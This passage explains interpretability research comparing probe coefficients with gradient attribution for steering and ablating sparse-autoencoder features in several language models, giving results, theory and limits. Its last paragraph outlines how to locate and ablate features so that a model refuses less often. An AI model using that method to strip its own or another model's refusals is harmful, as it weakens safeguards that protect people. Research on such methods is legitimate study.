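They compared this with the intervention's first-order effect, which they call its attribution. For each prompt, you calculate the gradient, which measures how sensitive the outcome is to a small change in each part of the activation vector, and multiply it by the change that the intervention makes. You then average over prompts. Interventions include steering, which adds a fixed amount of the feature's decoder direction at the last token, and ablation, which sets the feature's activation to zero at every token except the first.

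| Model | Median attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (steering) | Gradient has the right sign (ablation) | Probe has the right sign (ablation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The steering figures are for features chosen by FDFI, an importance score that allows for dependence between features. Guo and colleagues also steered the features with the largest probe coefficients by small amounts. The attribution correctly predicted the direction of the change for all 380 combinations of feature and task, and it predicted the size almost exactly. The probe coefficients typically overestimated the size by a factor of about 130 to 400.

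Sampling noise explains part of this gap. Many groups contain only a few prompts, so the slopes are noisy, and noise tends to make them large. In a simulation where the true slope equalled the attribution, the median ratio for the FDFI features was still only 7–23%, depending on the model. The observed 2.8–4.6% is clearly lower, so the gap is real, but a probe with more data would probably show a smaller gap.

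The sign figures are also hard to interpret because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at the last token, even if it fires earlier in the prompt, so the probe can score far below 50%. When the probe-implied change and the attribution were both clearly nonzero, their signs agreed in 54% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. Probes on activations averaged over all prompt tokens mostly avoided the false zeros, but they still overstated the effects, and their signs disagreed with the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases.

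### Three reasons for the gap

Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between the probe-implied change and the attribution combines three terms. One of them, the "Stein residual", arises when the outcome follows a curve and the probe fits a straight line. In one of their examples, the activation is either −1 or 1 and the outcome is its cube. The line through the two points has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both points.

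The omitted-variable term arises because other things change along with a feature in ordinary text. Suppose two parts of the activation vector are always equal and the outcome depends only on the second. A probe on the first part has a slope of 1, but changing the first part alone has no effect. For steering, the typical Stein residual and omitted-variable term were each at least about half as large as the probe coefficient. A probe with many features can account for some omitted variables, but only those among its inputs.

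The edit-gradient covariance arises when an intervention changes activations more on some prompts than on others and the language model is especially sensitive to changes on those prompts. It is zero for steering, which makes the same change on every prompt, but often matters for ablation, which removes a different amount on each.

The average effect attributed to ablating a feature is the sum of a mean-activation term and a covariance term. The mean-activation term is the feature's average activation multiplied by the model's average sensitivity to it. The covariance term accounts for activation and sensitivity varying together. Suppose a feature fires on 2 of 100 prompts, with activation 10, and the outcome changes by 0.5 per unit of activation on those two prompts and not at all on the others. The average activation is 0.2 and the average sensitivity is 0.01, so the mean-activation term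 gives a reduction of 0.002. The actual average reduction is 0.1, fifty times as large, and the covariance term accounts for the remaining 0.098.

Multiplying a probe's weight by the feature's mean activation has the same limitation. It applies one weight to every prompt, which is correct for the probe's own output because the probe is linear. But even if that weight happens to equal the language model's average sensitivity, the product captures only the mean-activation term of ablation's effect on the model. In the experiments, the covariance term was larger than the mean-activation term in 17% to 52% of cases, depending on the model, and adding it reversed the sign in 4% to 26%. Rare features are especially prone to a large covariance term because their activations vary so much relative to their mean.

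### Why rescaling can't close the gap

Guo and colleagues also prove a more general limit. Ordinary prompts move the activation vector only in certain directions, and an intervention can move it in others. Two language models could have the same activations and outputs on every ordinary prompt and still respond differently to the intervention. Unless you can rule this out in advance, no statistic based only on those activations and outputs determines the intervention's effect. This limit applies to standardised coefficients, correlations and differences between class means.

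A test on held-out prompts supports this. For each task, Guo and colleagues used several rules to pick sets of up to ten features, then ablated them. In all 28 combinations of model and task, features picked by attribution changed the outcome more than features picked by probe coefficient or by correlation. A correlation is the coefficient from a one-feature regression with both variables standardised, so putting the features on a common scale didn't remove the disadvantage. The comparison somewhat favours attribution, because that rule selects features directly for the largest predicted ablation effect.

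These results come from one layer per model, and Llama-3.1-8B supplied only 23 of the FDFI-selected cases. None of the eleven tasks is refusal. A logistic probe with many features might also do better than the single-feature linear fits used here. The attribution is an approximation for small changes. With steering at five times a feature's maximum activation, it was off by more than half its own size for most of the FDFI features.

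Guo and colleagues still consider observational scores useful for finding candidate features. For refusal, you could shortlist features with a probe, calculate each one's attribution on the model's own log-odds of refusing, and then ablate the most promising ones on new prompts to see whether the model refuses less often.
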